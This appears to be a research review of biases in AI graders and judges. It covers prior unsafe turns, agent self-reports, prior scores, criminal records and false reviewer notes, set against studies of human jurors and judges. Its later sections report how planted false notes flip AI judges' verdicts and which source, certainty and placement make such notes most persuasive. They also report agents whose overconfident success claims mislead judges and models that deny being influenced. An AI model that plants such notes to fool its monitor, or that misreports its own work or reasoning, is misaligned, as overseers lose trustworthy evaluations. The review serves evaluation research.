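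*CompanionSafe* (2026) trains a classifier for AI companions, CompanionGuard, to judge the latest reply in its context. For each unsafe conversation, the researchers found the first offending reply. They used the conversation up to just before that reply as a safe example and the conversation including it as an unsafe one, then discarded everything afterwards. These examples teach the classifier to recognise when a conversation first becomes unsafe, but they never include an acceptable reply that follows an unacceptable one. If the classifier treated one bad reply as making all later ones unsafe, these examples would not correct it.

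*DailySafe* (2026) comes closest to the right design, though it tests assistants, not graders, and the history it changes is relevant. In each of 60 cases, it edited one earlier user message and kept the final request, the images and the assistant's earlier replies fixed. In one case, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 metres and the user's vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres tall. GPT-6 Sol went along with the user's plan in 17.2% of runs when the risk was present and 85.0% when it wasn't. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3% and 73.3%. Across four models, when the edit removed the risk, the model went ahead in 70% to 83% of the runs in which it had previously intervened.

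Current models can pick out one earlier detail and change their answer because of it. A grader needs that ability when history matters, but it is little evidence of how models treat an earlier detail that doesn't matter. Replacing the vehicle's height with an unrelated request for stolen card numbers, for example, would test that.

Two other studies suggest what such a test would have to control for. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had audio models judge the safety of whole spoken dialogues and found that their accuracy depended considerably on which turn was harmful. Moving a harmful turn earlier could therefore change the verdict simply because of its position. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) added harmless Wikipedia documents to classifiers' inputs, and the verdicts tended to move towards "safe". This removed some false alarms but also hid unsafe content. The paper suggests that classifiers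 either associate encyclopedic text with safety or default to "safe" when the input gets complicated. A long innocent conversation might hide a harmful last message in the same way, so the test should check for this as well as for whether earlier misconduct makes a harmless last message look unsafe.

### Judging an agent's work

A grader assessing an AI agent's work usually sees a trajectory, which is a record of the agent's actions, its stated reasoning and what appeared on the screen. Past behaviour is harder to set aside when the question is whether the agent completed the task, because the grader is then judging the whole trajectory. An early mistake is relevant unless the agent repaired it.

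*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 trajectories of agents using computers and phones. Human annotators had labelled each trajectory a success or a failure. By default, each judge saw the last five screenshots plus the agent's reasoning and actions as text. The researchers then removed parts of this input.

Removing all of the agent's text lowered the judges' accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts. Removing the reasoning but keeping the actions lowered accuracy by 1.8 points and changed 11.6% of verdicts. Altering the screenshots changed 5% to 7% of verdicts, and rerunning the same judge at a temperature of 0.7 changed 6% to 9%. Removing all the text therefore changed about 14 to 17 percentage points more verdicts than rerunning the judge did. The verdicts depended heavily on the agent's own account of its work.

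The judges' reliance on the text is mostly justified, since their accuracy fell without it. Typed commands, for instance, may no longer be visible in the last few screenshots. But it also means that an agent that is wrong about its own success can mislead them. In two-thirds of their errors, the judges accepted an incomplete task, which Sun and colleagues link to confident closing claims in the text. On a harder subset with many such false successes, the best judge's accuracy dropped from 89.7% to 69.7%. This problem is separate from any leniency a model has towards its own earlier actions.

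The bias here favours the agent. A judge that relies on the agent's text might also react to an admission that the agent took a shortcut at step four and then redid the step properly. None of these ablations isolates an admission, so they don't show whether one would lower the verdict on work that ended up correct.

Scoring single steps also raises the question of how much of the trajectory the judge should see. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had six models score actions in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. In one task, an agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug away cold, took it out again, heated it and put it back. One of the six models, a typed decision model called JEV, scored how much each action had helped when shown different amounts of the trajectory.

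| Action | Trajectory up to the action | With its immediate result | Whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks around a second time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Puts the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Takes the mug out again | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Opens the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Heats the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

When JEV was shown only the past, it gave the mistake a high score and the step that began to undo it a low one. Showing it the later steps raised the repair's score, but the mistake still scored higher. Across 2,849 actions in 167 trajectories, showing JEV the whole trajectory changed an action's rank within its trajectory by an average of 3.30 places, compared with 1.95 when it was shown only the action's immediate result.

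The wording of the question mattered too. When Liu and colleagues asked whether the task would succeed after the action, JEV scored actions that achieved a subgoal only 0.05 higher than actions that did nothing. When they asked whether the action had helped, the difference was 0.36. The first question has the same answer for every step of a finished run, so steps score well or badly depending on how the run ended, whether or not they helped. This makes it unsuitable for grading steps separately. In training, an agent rewarded with JEV's answers to the second question completed 82.9% of tasks, compared with 69.3% for the first.

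These experiments varied what came after an action, so they don't show whether a misstep at the start lowers the score of a sound action later. Testing that would require two runs that reach the same state, one without mistakes and one after a repaired mistake, and then continue with the same action.

### Systems that count history on purpose

Sometimes a grader can't judge the last turn correctly without reading the earlier ones. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) has 100 four-turn conversations built around ten ways this happens. For example, a pronoun in the last message may refer to something risky, a request may be split across several turns, or an earlier judgement may no longer hold because someone's consent or health has changed.

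Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define the general problem, which they call conversational risk accumulation. Let $S$ be a session with turns $t_1, \dots, t_n$, let $y(S)=1$ mean that the session as a whole breaks the policy, let $g$ be a risk score for a single turn, and let $G$ be one that also takes the earlier turns into account. Risk has accumulated when

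$$y(S)=1, \qquad \max_i g(t_i) < \tau, \qquad \max_i G(t_i \mid S_{1 \ldots i-1}) \ge \theta$$

Every turn passes on its own, in other words, but the session fails and its history gives it away. Their simplest detector adds up three signals, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$R(t) = 0.35\,D(t) + 0.45\,A(t) + 0.20\,C(t)$$

$D$ measures how far the conversation has drifted from its stated purpose. $A$ measures how much sensitive information the model has disclosed about particular people or organisations, and gives disproportionate weight to nearly complete profiles. $C$ rises when the model refuses less often, which may mean a user is wearing it down.

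$C$ can indicate rising risk after a user has stopped misbehaving. Suppose a user makes one harmful request, which the model refuses, and then asks five harmless questions, which it answers. If a refusal is 1 and an answer is 0, the sequence is 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The best-fit line through it slopes down by one-seventh per turn, which counts as rising risk under the formula. The effect is limited because $C$ has the smallest weight and the refusal drops out of the calculation after a few more turns.

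The weighted sum performed poorly anyway. Its area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance) was about 0.60 on the researchers' first benchmark and 0.523 on a later one. A small neural network trained on the same signals and a few others reached 0.919 on conversations that included human-written attacks.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik's benchmark also corrects a flaw in an earlier one, CoSafe, where every risky session has three user turns and every safe one has a single turn. A detector could get a perfect score on CoSafe by counting turns. The newer benchmark pairs each risky session with a harmless one on the same topic, and both have eight user turns. These pairs are a good test of whether a detector reacts to length or topic, but a weaker test of whether it can disregard earlier misconduct, because none of the harmless sessions starts badly and ends well.

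Mathematical reasoning has its own deliberate use of history. Many process reward models, which score a solution step by step, learn from labels under which everything after the first error counts as wrong. The training data in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) follow this convention, with a negative label for the first mistaken step and every later one. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, explain the reasoning behind it. Once a solution contains an error, the later steps build on it, and it's no longer clear what it would mean for one of them to be correct by itself. They therefore attach the label to the solution so far, not to the isolated step. With 1 for "contains an error" and $\tau_{:t}$ for the first $t$ steps,

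$$y(\tau_{:t+1}) \ge y(\tau_{:t})$$

The label can change from 0 to 1 but never back. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) treats this as a design goal, and criticises another reward model for sometimes giving high rewards after a fatal error. ProcessBench, a common test described in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), only requires a reward model to identify the first erroneous step or report that there isn't one, so how the model judges later steps doesn't affect its result.

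The convention fits solutions that run straight from start to finish. Modern reasoning models often go back and fix their mistakes, and *Beyond the First Error* (2025) argues for different labels in that case. A step that builds on an error is still wrong, but a step that corrects the error or starts afresh without one is right. An invented solution shows the difference:

| Step | Correct by itself? | First-error convention | Corrections count |
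|---|---|---|---|
| There are 7 boxes of 8 pens | Yes | Right | Right |
| 7 × 8 = 54 | No | Wrong | Wrong |
| 54 + 10 = 64 | Yes | Wrong | Wrong |
| Wait, 7 × 8 is 56 | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| 56 + 10 = 66 | Yes | Wrong | Right |

Jia and colleagues set self-correction aside in their main analysis and say that their method can be adapted to it.

### Telling a specified use from a bias

A low score for the last step of that solution is correct under only one of the two rules, so we can't tell whether it shows a bias without checking the grader's instructions or labels. *TRACE* (2026) gives Llama Guard 3 a prompt under which an apparently benign last message counts as unsafe if the conversation is steering towards harm. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) uses a judge to check whether an assistant stays cautious after an openly harmful first turn, even when later questions look neutral. Llama Guard 4's standard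 instruction, by contrast, is to assess only the last message. If a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house and then asks how door locks work, a plain answer about locks could lose marks under the MTMCS-Bench rubric, but Llama Guard 4 should pass it.

A rule that mentions history doesn't excuse every effect of history, though. If the history has a part $r$ that the rule counts and a remainder $m$ that it doesn't, counterfactual invariance still applies to $m$:

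$$g(x, r, m) = g(x, r, m')$$

The output should also change with $r$ whenever the rule requires it, so the test needs two sets of counterfactual pairs. For a detector of accumulated risk, one set would add or remove a fragment of the forbidden procedure, which should change the output, and the other would add or remove an insult to the assistant, which should not. For a reward model that follows the first-error convention, an arithmetic mistake at step two should lower all the later scores, while a clumsy but valid step two should lower none.

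Another useful check is whether the score recovers once a mistake is corrected later in the solution. If the grading rule gives credit for corrections, a score that stays low is a bias, but under the first-error convention it matches the labels.

It also matters how developers use a session score, because it rates the whole session. If a developer uses it as the reward for the latest reply, a harmless and helpful answer loses marks because of something the user said ten turns earlier, even though the detector worked as intended. The first-error convention has a similar limit. It works well for finding where a solution first went wrong, but using it to reward individual steps gives a model no credit for noticing its own mistake.

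## Records of a person's past conduct

An AI grader may judge people, for example when it screens job applications, assesses refund claims or helps an investigator compare suspects. The file it reads may include convictions, complaints or bad habits that should not affect the decision. Courts have detailed rules for handling such information, and psychologists have tested how well judges and jurors follow them. These tests provide a human benchmark for AI graders.

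### The rule against character evidence

In US federal trials, *Rule 404* of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars using a person's character to prove that they acted in line with it on a particular occasion. Under its part on *Crimes, Wrongs, or Other Acts*, a prosecutor can't argue that a man charged with burglary probably did it because he has burgled before. But the earlier burglary may be admissible for another purpose, such as proving motive, intent, a plan or identity. If in the earlier burglary he used a home-made tool that left unusual marks, and the same marks appear on the new door, the prosecutor can use the earlier case to help show who broke in.

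The U.S. Code (2015) also has exceptions to the ban on character evidence. Defendants may offer evidence that they have a relevant good trait, and the prosecutor may then rebut it. In a homicide case, the prosecutor may show that the victim was peaceful if the defence claims that the victim attacked first.

The same conviction can therefore be forbidden evidence for one question and required for another.

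| Use of an earlier conviction | Position in US federal courts |
|---|---|
| To show that the defendant tends to commit such crimes | Barred |
| To show motive, plan, knowledge or identity | May be admitted |
| To cast doubt on a witness's honesty | Allowed within limits, and presumptively barred after ten years |
| To prove that someone charged with illegally having a gun was a felon | Usually the fact of the conviction, without its violent details |
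| To set the sentence | Counts, through a points system |

A past burglary presumably makes a new one more likely, so courts need a justification for excluding evidence of it. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), explain that some rules exclude relevant evidence because verdicts should be more accurate without it. Jurors may give a past conviction too much weight, or care less about convicting wrongly when the defendant seems like a bad person. Other rules protect something outside the trial. For example, courts exclude what clients tell their lawyers, however informative, because clients would otherwise stop being frank.

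A record may also be counted twice. If the police looked for their suspect among people with similar convictions, the record partly explains why this person is on trial. It is then weaker evidence of guilt than if the police had found the person by other means.

The argument from accuracy depends on who is judging, because a grader that gave a conviction exactly the weight it deserved would become less accurate if the conviction were hidden. The argument from policy applies to any grader, even one that judges probabilities perfectly.

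### Whether jurors can disregard a record

When jurors hear inadmissible evidence, the judge usually tells them to disregard it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay et al., 2006) combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants in total. Inadmissible evidence moved verdicts toward the side it supported, and a small but consistent effect remained even when jurors were told to disregard it. Jurors may comply better when the judge explains why the evidence is inadmissible.

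The average effect of a criminal record is modest too. *Prior Conviction Evidence* (Schmittat, 2022), a review of 28 experimental samples, cites an earlier meta-analysis of 19 samples that found a correlation of 0.12 between a prior conviction and judgements of guilt. If half of all defendants had a record and jurors convicted half overall, this correlation would mean that they convicted 56% of defendants with a record and 44% of those without.

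The effect depends a lot on the details of the record. In one experiment that Schmittat reviewed, a recent conviction for a similar crime raised ratings of guilt. After deliberating, jurors gave lower guilt ratings to a defendant with a recent conviction for a different crime than to one with no record, perhaps because jurors expect offenders to stick to one kind of crime. A conviction for indecently assaulting a child produced the most prejudice, whether or not it resembled the charge.

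Deliberation can also magnify the effect of a defendant's record. In a Canadian experiment about a burglary, 45% of people judging alone convicted the defendant when they knew of a previous burglary, compared with 40% when they didn't. Among groups that discussed the case, 40% convicted when they knew of the previous burglary, and none did when they didn't know.

In *On the Inefficacy of Limiting Instructions*, Wissler and Saks (1985) told mock jurors that they could use a defendant's record to judge his credibility as a witness, but not to decide whether he was guilty. The record increased convictions and had no effect on credibility ratings, so the jurors had evidently used it to decide guilt. A developer who tells a model to consider a person's history "only for context" is asking it to make the same kind of separation between permitted and forbidden uses.

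Telling jurors to disregard evidence can also backfire by drawing attention to it, and some mock jurors overcorrect, becoming more lenient than people who never heard it. Wistrich and colleagues conclude from the earlier literature that people can disregard information more easily when their decision doesn't depend on it, when it isn't vivid or upsetting, when they aren't mentally overloaded and, above all, when they have reason to doubt that it is true. A genuine conviction doesn't meet the last condition. Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, tested four ways to help jurors, including making them suspicious of the evidence, giving them a substantive reason to disregard it and having them commit to doing so.

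### Whether judges do better

Judges have legal training and practice in excluding evidence, so they might do better. Wistrich and colleagues tested this on 265 judges at five conferences. Each judge decided several short cases, and in each case only some judges saw a piece of inadmissible information. For the cases about a private admission to a lawyer, sexual history, an old conviction, a protected admission and an illegal confession, the last column below includes only judges who had ruled against using the information.

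| Inadmissible information | Decision | Judges not shown it | Judges shown it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A settlement demand of $175,000 | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| A settlement demand of $10 million | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| The plaintiff's private admission to a lawyer | Found for the plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| The sexual history of an alleged rape victim | Convicted | 49.1% | 20.0% |
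| The plaintiff's old fraud conviction | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| The defendant's protected admission | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| Drugs and a gun found in the disputed search | Found the search justified | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| An illegally obtained confession | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% |

In a study of judges, a plaintiff's old conviction is the closest match to a record of past conduct in an AI grader's input. The plaintiff had lost the use of an arm because of a faulty machine, and the judges had to set damages for pain and suffering. Fourteen years earlier, he had been convicted of swindling elderly people out of their savings. Judges who excluded the conviction still awarded 12% less on average than judges who never saw it, and their median award was $400,000 rather than $500,000. The evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.075), and it doesn't show whether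 the judges disliked the man or doubted his account of his pain. Doubts about his pain would at least be relevant to the award.

The protected admission has an even closer parallel in AI training. In the case the judges considered, a man convicted of possessing methamphetamine agreed to help the prosecution, which promised not to use what he revealed against him. He then admitted to helping make the drug in a way that endangered a 15-year-old. All 12 judges in the analysis who did not see the admission gave the minimum sentence of 78 months. Of the 13 who saw it and refused to raise the offence level because of it, only six gave the minimum.

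The prosecution's promise is meant to make honesty safe, but it fails if the sentencing judge can't disregard the admission. OpenAI tried to avoid the same problem by keeping a model's confession separate from the reward for its main answer. With only 25 judges, the size of the effect is uncertain, but they all had strong professional reasons to follow the rule.

The same defendant's earlier convictions for larceny and minor drug possession did count, because under the sentencing guidelines they add points that help set his sentencing range. The judges therefore had to consider these convictions while ignoring another part of his past.

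The judges seemed able to ignore the result of a search and an illegally obtained confession. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges may use rules of thumb to decide whether a search was justified, instead of estimating each time how likely it was to find something. But the tests could have missed modest effects. The experiment on the search had an 87.4% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points but only a 20.5% chance of detecting one of 10 points.

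### Personal details in a criminal investigation

Researchers testing language models have more often varied who a suspect is than what the suspect has done before. In *Can We Entrust Justice to AI?*, Lee, Kang and Shin (2026) took neutrally worded murder mysteries, added the characters' gender, race or relationship to one another, and checked whether the models' reasoning and conclusions stayed the same.

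The added details influenced every model to some degree. Race and gender had relatively little effect on the reasoning, but relationships, particularly hostile ones, had much more. The largest model was the most stable, though several small models did better than much larger ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that developers have focused on bias about identity and neglected bias about relationships.

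The added details often affected a model's reasoning extensively, even when its conclusion remained correct. An investigator who reads that reasoning to decide where to look next could therefore focus on a suspect the model did not name as the culprit. Models also stated that a detail was irrelevant when it had already influenced their conclusions. In the earlier experiments by Marioriyad and colleagues, judges mostly failed to mention the labels that influenced their choices. A model's statement that a detail doesn't matter is apparently no more reliable than silence as a sign that the model ignored it.

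A hostile relationship may be relevant, however. In a real investigation, a quarrel with the victim can be evidence of motive, and Rule 404 allows past acts to be used to show motive. A model that scrutinised the victim's enemy more closely could be making a reasonable inference. It would be mistaken if the scenario had already ruled that person out, or if it treated hostility as proof. Race and gender are much more clearly irrelevant, and the models were more stable on those. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that relationship details affect reasoning than that the effect is entirely unjustified.

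Researchers could test the effect of a criminal record in the same way, by giving a suspect a conviction unrelated to the murder, such as an old one for tax fraud. In the neutral control version, the suspect could have a job in tax accounting instead.

### Simulated jurors and defendants' backgrounds

JuryBench, a set of 500 invented criminal cases, also varies the defendant while keeping the alleged crime and the evidence fixed. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026), each case has one defendant whose background fits a common stereotype and another whose background contradicts it, such as a wealthy and successful defendant from a marginalised group. Twenty models played 12 jurors with political views from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, producing 432,000 decisions.

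Simulated jurors were generally harsher towards defendants whose backgrounds were opposed to their own and more lenient towards those with similar backgrounds. This match between juror and defendant mattered more than the other factors tested, though the juror's ideology also had a strong effect. The backgrounds were social profiles, so the results show that a defendant's background can affect a simulated verdict but don't measure the effect of a criminal record.

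These results are also weak evidence of how the models would behave as ordinary graders. The experimenters told each model to play a juror with a given identity and politics, and some prejudice may be part of playing that person well. Some lawyers already rehearse their cases with simulated juries like these, and a simulation without prejudice would poorly predict a prejudiced jury's verdict. To test whether the models themselves are biased, the experimenters would need to show them the same pairs of defendants with no juror profile and a plain instruction to apply the law.

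Wu also measured how a statement from the defendant affected the verdict. The statements asked for sympathy, justified the act, expressed remorse or combined these. A legal expert rated the severity of each possible charge from 0 (not guilty) to 15 (most serious), so Wu could compare verdicts with and without a statement. In 15 of the 20 models, the statement made the average verdict harsher.

| Model | Average change in severity | More lenient verdicts | Harsher verdicts |
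|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.55 | 15.0% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.11 | 8.8% | 9.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.39 | 7.9% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3 | +0.59 | 11.2% | 18.9% |

Between 14% and 32% of verdicts changed, depending on the model, though some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Wu suggests that jurors may take an emotional appeal as a sign of guilt or inconsistency. An AI grader might similarly count an apology or admission against the person making it. But a defendant's account is legitimate evidence about what happened, unlike the defendant's social background. If someone charged with murder says "I reacted in a moment of panic", a juror can reasonably use this to choose between murder and manslaughter. Testing the effect of remorse alone would require two statements with the same facts, only one of which includes an apology.

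### When models refuse to count a bad past

Models don't always hold bad behaviour against people. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked models to choose between two patients who needed the same kidney. Patient A had no history of harming their own health. Patient B had drunk heavily, used drugs, smoked or eaten badly, and had either stopped or continued after the diagnosis. The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. They compared the models' answers with those of people in an earlier study that used the same scenarios.

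The models and the humans agreed almost exactly on whether patient B was responsible for the behaviour, with averages of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. However, most human participants gave the kidney to patient A, while the models mostly chose to decide at random. The models also endorsed the view that it would be unfair to allocate the kidney on the basis of patient B's behaviour.

More reasoning did not bring the models closer to the human choice. In most model families, it led them to assign more responsibility to patient B, but if anything it moved the allocation further towards chance. Hosseini and colleagues take this as a sign of a stable moral position, because more reasoning should have helped if the models were merely failing to connect the two judgements. They found similar patterns when the scarce treatment was for lung cancer or a damaged hip, and when they asked each question in a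 separate conversation.

The models also assigned patient B much less responsibility when the patient had no access to information about the health risks. This made a bigger difference to their judgements than to those of the human participants. The models therefore used the patient's past to assess blame, but did not use that blame when allocating the kidney.

The kidney study is good evidence that a penalty for past behaviour isn't inevitable in a language model, but its test was unusually explicit. The patients differed mainly in their history, and the researchers asked the models directly about responsibility and fairness. In a murder file or a job application, the same kind of information is one detail among many, and nobody asks whether using it would be fair. A model could state the same principle it did in the kidney study and still give a slightly lower score to an applicant with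 a conviction. Lee and colleagues found that models were influenced by details the models themselves called irrelevant, which makes this more plausible.

A random draw isn't necessarily the right answer either. Even if blame should play no part, a doctor may have a medical reason to consider patient B's drinking if continued heavy drinking makes a transplant less likely to succeed. The scenarios don't separate this medical reason from blame for past drinking. A clearer test would state that both patients have the same medical outlook, so that only blame could justify treating them differently.

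### Auditing a criminal record in hiring

A correspondence experiment applies the idea of counterfactual pairs to job applications. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used real applications from 801 people for teaching jobs in Texas. They changed names, pronouns and other clues to make eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. Eight models gave each version a hiring score from 1 to 5.

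The models generally rated female applicants moderately higher than male ones, and Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants moderately higher than white ones. The general pattern remained when GPT-3.5 was told to follow anti-discrimination guidelines. These models are now old, and the researchers did not vary criminal records, but the results are still a reason not to assume the direction of a bias. A model might penalise a conviction, ignore it, or overcompensate and favour the applicant who has one.

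The method would work for convictions with a few changes. The human studies suggest varying how recent the offence was and how closely it relates to the job. They also show that saying nothing about a record is a different control from stating that there is none. In a Swiss experiment that Schmittat reviewed, a similar earlier conviction raised guilty verdicts by about 20% compared with an explicitly clean record, but it made no significant difference compared with saying nothing. An audit that used only an explicitly clean record as its control could therefore make a reward for a clean record look like a penalty for a conviction.

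Gaebler and colleagues checked that the models had detected the changes by asking them to state each applicant's race and gender. In most cases, more than 90% of the answers matched the race and gender the researchers intended. A similar question about the applicant's convictions would show whether a model had read the record and disregarded it, or had missed it in a long file.

The audit also needs separate results for convictions the employer may lawfully consider and those it may not. Suppose a school must reject anyone convicted of violence against a child but must disregard a shoplifting conviction from 20 years ago. If a model wrongly lowered the shoplifter's score, averaging the score drops for both convictions would hide the error, because most of the average would come from the conviction the school must count.

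## Earlier scores and failure notes on the same work

Graders may also see earlier negative judgments of the work they are grading. For example, a draft may come back for grading with its previous score of 2 out of 5 attached, or a judge may receive an AI agent's files along with a reviewer's note that the agent left its task unfinished.

In a revision loop, one model writes, another grades, and any draft below the pass mark goes back for another attempt. Drafts that pass leave the loop, so every earlier score a grader sees there is a failing one. Earlier scores and notes concern the work or a previous version of it, unlike an author's old criminal conviction, so it is harder to argue that a grader should ignore them.

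### A failing score on an earlier draft

Kapetanovic and colleagues designed their prior-score experiment to resemble a revision loop, so every prior score was failing. They used 20 texts, five each for summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. They had asked for "competent but not exceptional" work and screened the results by hand. The table shows how each judge's scores changed when the prompt included the full metadata (the revision label, attempt number and prior score).

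| Judge | Score shift | 95% interval | Cohen's d | Change in acceptance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
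| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.050 to −0.001 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight intervals lie below zero, two of them only just. Claude's interval is wide because the effect varied a lot from text to text. Model size doesn't predict the effect, which was far larger for the smallest Llama model than for the two larger ones. The rises in acceptance for those two are within the margin of error. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so figures for current judges may be quite different.

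A 22-point drop in acceptance would make a real revision loop considerably longer. Suppose that 60% of revised drafts would pass if the judge had no metadata, and that each round is independent. The average draft would then need about 1.7 gradings to pass. At 38% acceptance, it would need about 2.6, and each extra failure would add another failing score to the next judge's input.

The shift also varied by type of task, averaging −0.34 for factual answers, −0.32 for summaries, −0.28 for creative writing and only −0.05 for code review. The rubric doesn't explain the difference between code review and summarisation, because both used the same one. Code may give a judge firmer evidence to rely on, but this is a guess, since there were only five texts of each type.

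The revision label alone generally lowered scores less than the full metadata did. In some settings, revised work scores higher. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), a simulation in which language models wrote and reviewed research papers, the AI reviewers rewarded revisions disproportionately.

### Whether the earlier score's value matters

Anchoring is the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull people's estimates towards it. Kapetanovic and colleagues recount the classic demonstration, in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then guessed what percentage of African countries were in the UN. Estimates were 25% after the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% after it stopped at 65. If AI judges anchor in the same way, an earlier score of 1.0 should lower the new score more than an earlier score of 3.9.

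The researchers tested this on one piece of creative writing, which they chose because it was likely to show a strong effect. They recorded the probability that GPT-4.1 assigned to each possible first digit of its score. Without metadata, the probability was 0.926 for a 5 and 0.074 for a 4. With the full metadata, the probability of a 4 was 1.000 to three decimal places, and it made practically no difference whether the prior score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. On this text, the score apparently depended on whether an earlier attempt had failed, not on how badly it had failed. The average score was 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 with the revision label and 4.36 with the prior score.

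On one of the summaries, however, the score GPT-4.1 gave rose by about 0.27 for each extra point of prior score, as ordinary anchoring would predict. Llama 3.2 3B showed a weak version of the fixed penalty on its test text, and the two larger Llama models hardly reacted. The evidence that the presence of a failing score matters more than its value therefore comes mainly from one model and one text. The attempt number may also cause part of the penalty.

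Scores also dropped in the middle of the scale, where they could also have risen, so the effect was not limited to judges giving fewer top marks of 5.00. In 60 combinations of judge and text, the average score without metadata was at least 3.0 and below 4.5. The full metadata lowered 50 of these averages, and the mean change across all 60 was −0.23.

### Wrong labels on real messages

The 20 texts have no agreed correct scores, so the researchers measured errors against human judgement using 441 items from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had labelled each item compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier, Llama 3 8B, had classified 219 correctly and 222 incorrectly.

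GPT-4.1 then judged the 222 misclassified items. It corrected 21.6% of them with no metadata and 23.0% with only a revision label, but 11.3% when the metadata included the old, wrong label. For the 219 items that the classifier had got right, the researchers attached a randomly chosen wrong label instead. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these items fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and the share of its answers that matched the wrong label rose from 11.4% to 18.7%.

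Even without seeing the old label, GPT-4.1 repeated the classifier's mistake on 65.8% of the misclassified items. When two models tend to make the same mistakes, the earlier verdict is worth less than an independent opinion, but it may also be more persuasive. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) reports more than ten million trials on 12 models, which showed that a model adopts a suggested answer more readily if it already rates that answer as likely. A model is therefore especially prone to accept the kinds of error it tends to make itself.

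### A false note from an expert

Tools might help a judge resist a wrong verdict by letting it check the work for itself. *Grounded but Not Immune* tested this on judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. The judges assessed records of AI agents' work from five datasets, and automatic checks had established whether each run succeeded.

Each judge first assessed a run three times without a note, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with a note in the system prompt. According to the note, a domain expert had reviewed the run and confidently determined either that the agent had met all the requirements or that it had left some unmet. The note always contradicted the judge's majority verdict, so it was false whenever the judge had been right. The table gives the harmful flip rates.

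| Dataset | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3 235B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database tasks | 48% | 26% | 77% | 48% |
| File tasks | 40% | 10% | 57% | 29% |
| Web research | 36% | 27% | 14% | 6% |
| Terminal tasks | 39% | 18% | 33% | 14% |
| Software fixes | 37% | 3% | 12% | 36% |
| All five combined | 38% | 11% | 24% | 28% |

No judge was immune on any dataset. Without a note, Opus was the most accurate of the four, at 76.3%, but it had the highest harmful flip rate overall. Sonnet had the lowest, though it had an advantage on the terminal tasks and software fixes, where the agent was also Sonnet 4.6 and the judge may have favoured its own work. Qwen's 77% is based on only 47 correct verdicts. Taking a majority of three reduces chance flips but doesn't remove them, so the lowest rates may be partly noise.

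Judges also reacted to a much weaker note, in which someone said they had only skimmed the run but thought the agent might not have finished. On average across judges and datasets, this note overturned 11% of correct verdicts, compared with 31% for the expert's note. Passing remarks like this are probably more common in real prompts than confident false verdicts from experts.

More investigation didn't reliably help. The harmful flip rate rose with the number of turns for the two Claude judges but fell for the two open-weight judges. The researchers did not control the number of turns, so difficult runs may have led to both more checking and more flips.

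### What makes a note persuasive

To compare different notes, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.6 failed runs and a list of seven or nine possible error types, and asked which ones each run contained. They then added a note attributing all the listed errors to the run. Each percentage below is the share of initially unmarked error types that Sonnet marked after seeing the note.

| What the researchers varied | Effect of each version |
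|---|---|
| Source | Domain expert 80%, reviewer 69%, no named source 62%, automated checker 54%, another LLM judge 38% |
| Certainty | "Definitely" 62%, "likely" 41%, "appearing to" 35%, "possibly" 22% |
| Purpose | Stating that the errors are there 46–65%, asking the judge to check for them 22–24% |
| Place | End of the system prompt 77%, user message after the run 66%, assistant turn after the run 43% |

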